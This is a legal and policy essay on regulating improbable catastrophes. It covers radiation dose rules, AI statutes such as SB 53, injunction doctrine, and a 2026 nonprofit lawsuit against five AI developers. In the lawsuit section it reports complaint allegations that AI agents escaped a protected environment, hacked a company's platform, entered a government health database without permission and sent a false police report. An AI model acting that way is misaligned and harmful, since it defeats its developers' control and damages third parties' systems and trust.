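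A common estimate is that each sievert of radiation adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If a million people each receive an extra 0.1 millisieverts, about a thirtieth of what an average American gets from natural sources in a year, the linear model predicts five deaths. If there is a safe dose and 0.1 millisieverts is below it, the extra radiation kills nobody. No study could tell which is right by counting deaths, because roughly 200,000 of those million people would die of cancer anyway.

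The dispute over whether radiation has a safe dose resembles the dispute over de minimis thresholds, but a de minimis threshold marks a risk small enough to ignore, while below a biological threshold there would be no risk. The evidence for a biological threshold is not strong. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model, which assumes that any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation* (Richardson et al., 2023) reports that among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with the dose, including among workers whose total doses were low.

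How much the change would matter depends on what replaces ALARA. American rules ordinarily limit the dose a member of the public may receive from a licensed operation to 1 millisievert a year. On the linear model, a year at that limit carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, five times the yearly risk that the plant imposes on each resident. People near reactors receive far less than the limit, but if a fixed limit replaced ALARA, operators would lose a legal reason to keep doses that low.

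The order gave the commission nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, which put the final deadline in November 2026. The Energy Department makes safety rules for its own laboratories and reactors, and in January 2026 its secretary, Chris Wright, decided to drop ALARA from the department's directives.

Separately from routine radiation, the commission has had a numerical goal for the chance of a meltdown since 1986. An accident should add no more than a tenth of 1 per cent to a nearby resident's ordinary risk of accidental death. That increase is about 5 in 10 million a year, and the plant's risk is 20 times as high. The goal is unusual in stating a probability that officials consider low enough, although, like Huemer's limit per person, it does not depend on how many people would die together.

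### The federal case against binding limits on AI

The Trump administration makes a similar complaint about limits on artificial intelligence. In a December 2025 executive order, it argued that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules, especially a patchwork of state laws, and set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in 2026 the administration still declined to regulate AI on a large scale, for fear of harming the country's ability to compete with China. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves but has expressed openness to more guardrails.

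The clearest result of this policy is the accord that he and leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks while they train and deploy their models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord sets no mandatory timeline or sanction.

Lost innovation is a cost, and one can estimate how much added safety would offset it. Suppose binding limits reduced American output by 1 per cent, or about $300 billion a year. At $10 million a life, that equals 30,000 deaths. The limits would be worth their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans by about 1 in 11,000. Officials can reasonably oppose the limits if they think the danger is much smaller than that, or that limits would hardly reduce it,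 but they cannot oppose them on grounds of cost alone if they accept the estimates of the companies' own leaders.

The argument about China has the same form as the argument about a careless rival, and the same conditions apply. But a government has more options than a firm. It can bind all its own companies at once and negotiate with the other country, so it has less excuse for acting as if its only option were to join the race.

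### A line drawn at fifty people

California's SB 53, passed after the veto of SB 1047, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 60 people.

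Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that appears to use the same threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 people or $1 billion.

A line like this sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. If a legislature applied the 50-person line to industrial plants, a workshop with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an explosion that killed 40 people would fall below it, although the expected harm is four deaths a year. A plant with a 1 in 1 billion annual chance of killing a million people would fall above it, although the expected harm is one death in a thousand years. The words "foreseeable and material" might exclude the second plant, but they specify no probability, and people who disagree about tiny probabilities will disagree about what is material. The definition also puts 51 deaths and 8 billion deaths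 in the same category.

This is less of a defect than it seems, because SB 53 uses the definition mainly to decide which risks large developers must cover in their published safety plans. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of those plans. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision the residents would least like to leave to the plant's owners.

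New York's legislators tried to limit that choice with a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Judges would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

### Orders against harm that has not happened

A resident who cannot persuade a legislature could ask a judge to stop the plant. She needs an *injunction*, a court order that forbids or requires an action, because damages after an accident would be useless to her.

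American federal courts make it difficult to get an injunction before trial when the danger is improbable. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar that they thought would injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants an injunction before trial must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order is in the public interest. The Court rejected a lower court's more lenient standard, which required only a possibility of irreparable harm. A resident with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year would not meet the Supreme Court's standard, because her death, though irreparable, is not likely.

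Someone who sues over a small risk of catastrophe may not get a hearing. Two men sued in 2008 to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider because they feared it might destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010) that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that entitled anyone to sue. The residents in *Duke Power* could sue because the planned reactors would also affect them immediately, for example by warming the lakes they used.

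Other courts have been more willing to act on a risk. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state's permission. Villagers feared that the ground would sink and the chemicals would leak or explode. The Illinois Supreme Court found serious harm highly probable and upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the court had required too much certainty. In his view, the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be to justify an injunction.

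Ryan's sliding scale is close to multiplying harm by probability, so it would not automatically protect the town. A judge who weighed harm and cost in money would probably let the plant run but order the owners to install the cooling system, the same result as under the Hand formula.

Judges sometimes take a middle course of this kind. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping mining waste into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached Duluth's drinking water. A federal appeals court could not say that anyone was more likely than not to fall ill. It refused to close the plant immediately but required the company to stop polluting the air and the lake within a reasonable time.

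### Whether judges are better placed than agencies

Johnson argues that when the US government carries out dangerous research itself, its agencies are likely to judge improbable catastrophes badly, and generalist judges may have surprising advantages. His view is nearly the opposite of a common objection to such suits, that judges know little about reactors or particle physics and should leave these risks to experts.

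Johnson points out that agencies tolerate less risk from others than they take themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private activity has a 1 in a million chance of killing one person. The Energy Department started the Brookhaven collider after the safety studies described earlier, one of which had at first accepted an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000. An agency applying the stricter standard would hardly have accepted that limit. The department later upgraded the collider and extended its programme. Johnson says it did so without any new safety assessment.

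His other example is NASA, which powers some spacecraft with plutonium. If one burned up on reentry, he writes, it could spread enough radioactive material to kill thousands and perhaps millions of people. Nobody serious claims this is probable, but he argues that the expected deaths can still be numerous and that the government keeps doing more research on this scale.

Johnson gives several reasons for distrusting an agency's judgment of its own project. The agency wants the project to go ahead, its goals can drift from those Congress set, and its scientists are subject to the same psychological biases as everyone else. He doubts that politicians will correct this, partly because a danger that sounds like science fiction is hard to take seriously. A judge's career, by contrast, does not depend on whether the collider runs.

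The law gives judges little opportunity to use this advantage. The government is immune from most suits unless Congress has waived the immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for damages but not injunctions, and exempts policy decisions that officials have discretion to make. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mainly with how agencies make rules and decide cases, and has almost no provisions for an agency whose own activities endanger the public. Congress passed both Acts in 1946, before the era of large government experiments. Johnson wants courts to hear suits over such dangers and to judge the risk without deferring to the agency.

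His argument is strongest about self-interest, which is a problem beyond government laboratories too. The companies that signed the White House accord will also judge their own projects, and an administration that regards AI as a contest with China has its own reasons to want them to succeed. His argument is weaker about competence. A judge with no stake in a collider still has to decide which physicist to believe, and if the case depends on a probability such as 1 in 50 million, she may do no better than the agency.

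Courts also consider one danger at a time, so Sunstein's objection applies to them too. The lawyer Peter Huber argued in *Safety and the Second Best* (1985) that judges are too hard on new technologies because the people whom old technologies would have killed are not in the courtroom. A judge hearing a case brought by neighbours of a planned reactor would hear from people who feared an accident, but not from those who would die from coal smoke if the reactor weren't built. This matters a good deal for nuclear power but less for the Brookhaven collider, since nobody would have died for lack of it.

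### The suit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court, asking it to stop companies from developing more advanced AI. The plaintiffs, whose work includes consumer advocacy and online safety, are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

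Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own words. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25 per cent risk that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say that the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger.

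The groups also allege that harm has already begun. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The groups allege that AI agents from the defendant companies also tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They say that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. No court has ruled on these allegations.

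The legal claim is narrower than the rhetoric. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
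- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can get out of their developers' control

Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the plaintiffs think these practices violate three of the state's public policies: promoting the safe development of advanced AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access.

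A *public nuisance* is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a community, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprints a statement in which Platkin says the companies are causing one "by knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". The alleged hacking fits the traditional idea of a nuisance fairly well, because it interferes with property that people are using now. The alleged danger of extinction fits less well. A court that accepted it would be treating exposure to a risk as an interference in itself, an idea Rowe and Oberdiek disagree about.

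Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent the money to protect its existing mission, and not merely to prepare a lawsuit. The plaintiffs may therefore avoid the problem that stopped the collider suit, since they need not prove that anyone will probably die.

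According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs want two court orders. One would forbid the defendants to develop or deploy any system more capable than their most capable system on the day of the complaint. The other would forbid them to let AI systems independently carry out or direct research on more capable systems. Neither order would withdraw models that people already use, including those the plaintiffs accuse of causing harm.

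None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued generally against restrictions in August, writing that it seemed "inherently problematic" to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. Athrappully quotes him as expecting AI to bring more people prosperity, health and freedom. His point about concentration is a weak objection to this suit, because the freeze would bind five of the leading developers and let everyone else catch up.

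The companies could argue more persuasively that California's legislature has already considered these dangers and chosen, in SB 53, to require published safety plans, and that a judge should not replace that choice with a ban. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that nobody may use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits. SB 53 does not clearly permit anyone to build a dangerous model, so the ruling would not necessarily end the case, but it might make a judge cautious.

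They could also say that their leaders' predictions are guesses. Amodei's 25 per cent covers many ways things could go badly, and he did not derive it from a test. But if a judge adopted Ryan's sliding scale, the plaintiffs would not need a figure nearly that high. When California judges consider an injunction before trial, they weigh both the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can partly make up for a weak showing on the other.

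A bigger difficulty may be that the freeze would protect the public only to the extent that developers outside the case, including foreign ones, did not build the same systems. A judge would also need a way to measure whether a new model was more capable than an old one, when it might be better at mathematics and worse at something else. If she found the hacking allegations convincing, she could order the companies to contain their agents more securely during tests, which would be much easier to enforce than the freeze.

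Some of the defendants might not mind a binding rule. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all voiced support in October for an industry-wide slowdown. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. In September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a separate suit alleging that four of the companies being sued for going too fast have already made such an agreement, possibly harming paying subscribers. A court order or a statute could bind all the companies without their having to agree with each other.

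### The states' cases

State governments have instead acted on harm that they say has already happened to consumers. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. He alleges that the company misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT, and that it harmed children, for example by giving them guidance on self-harm, and provided information to school shooters. He brought the case partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

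In September Florida also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies that applied to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", a position that the argument about rivals supports.

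Eight other states sued OpenAI in October in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or other people. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

The states avoid the hardest part of the collider suit because they can point to specific people they say ChatGPT has hurt. Those alleged injuries may be enough for penalties, but they are weaker support for an order about self-improving models, since a chatbot that gave a teenager terrible advice and a system that escaped human control would be dangerous for different reasons. The order would also depend on the word "ensure". No engineer can rule out every failure, so a judge who granted the order would have to decide what chance of failure was acceptable.
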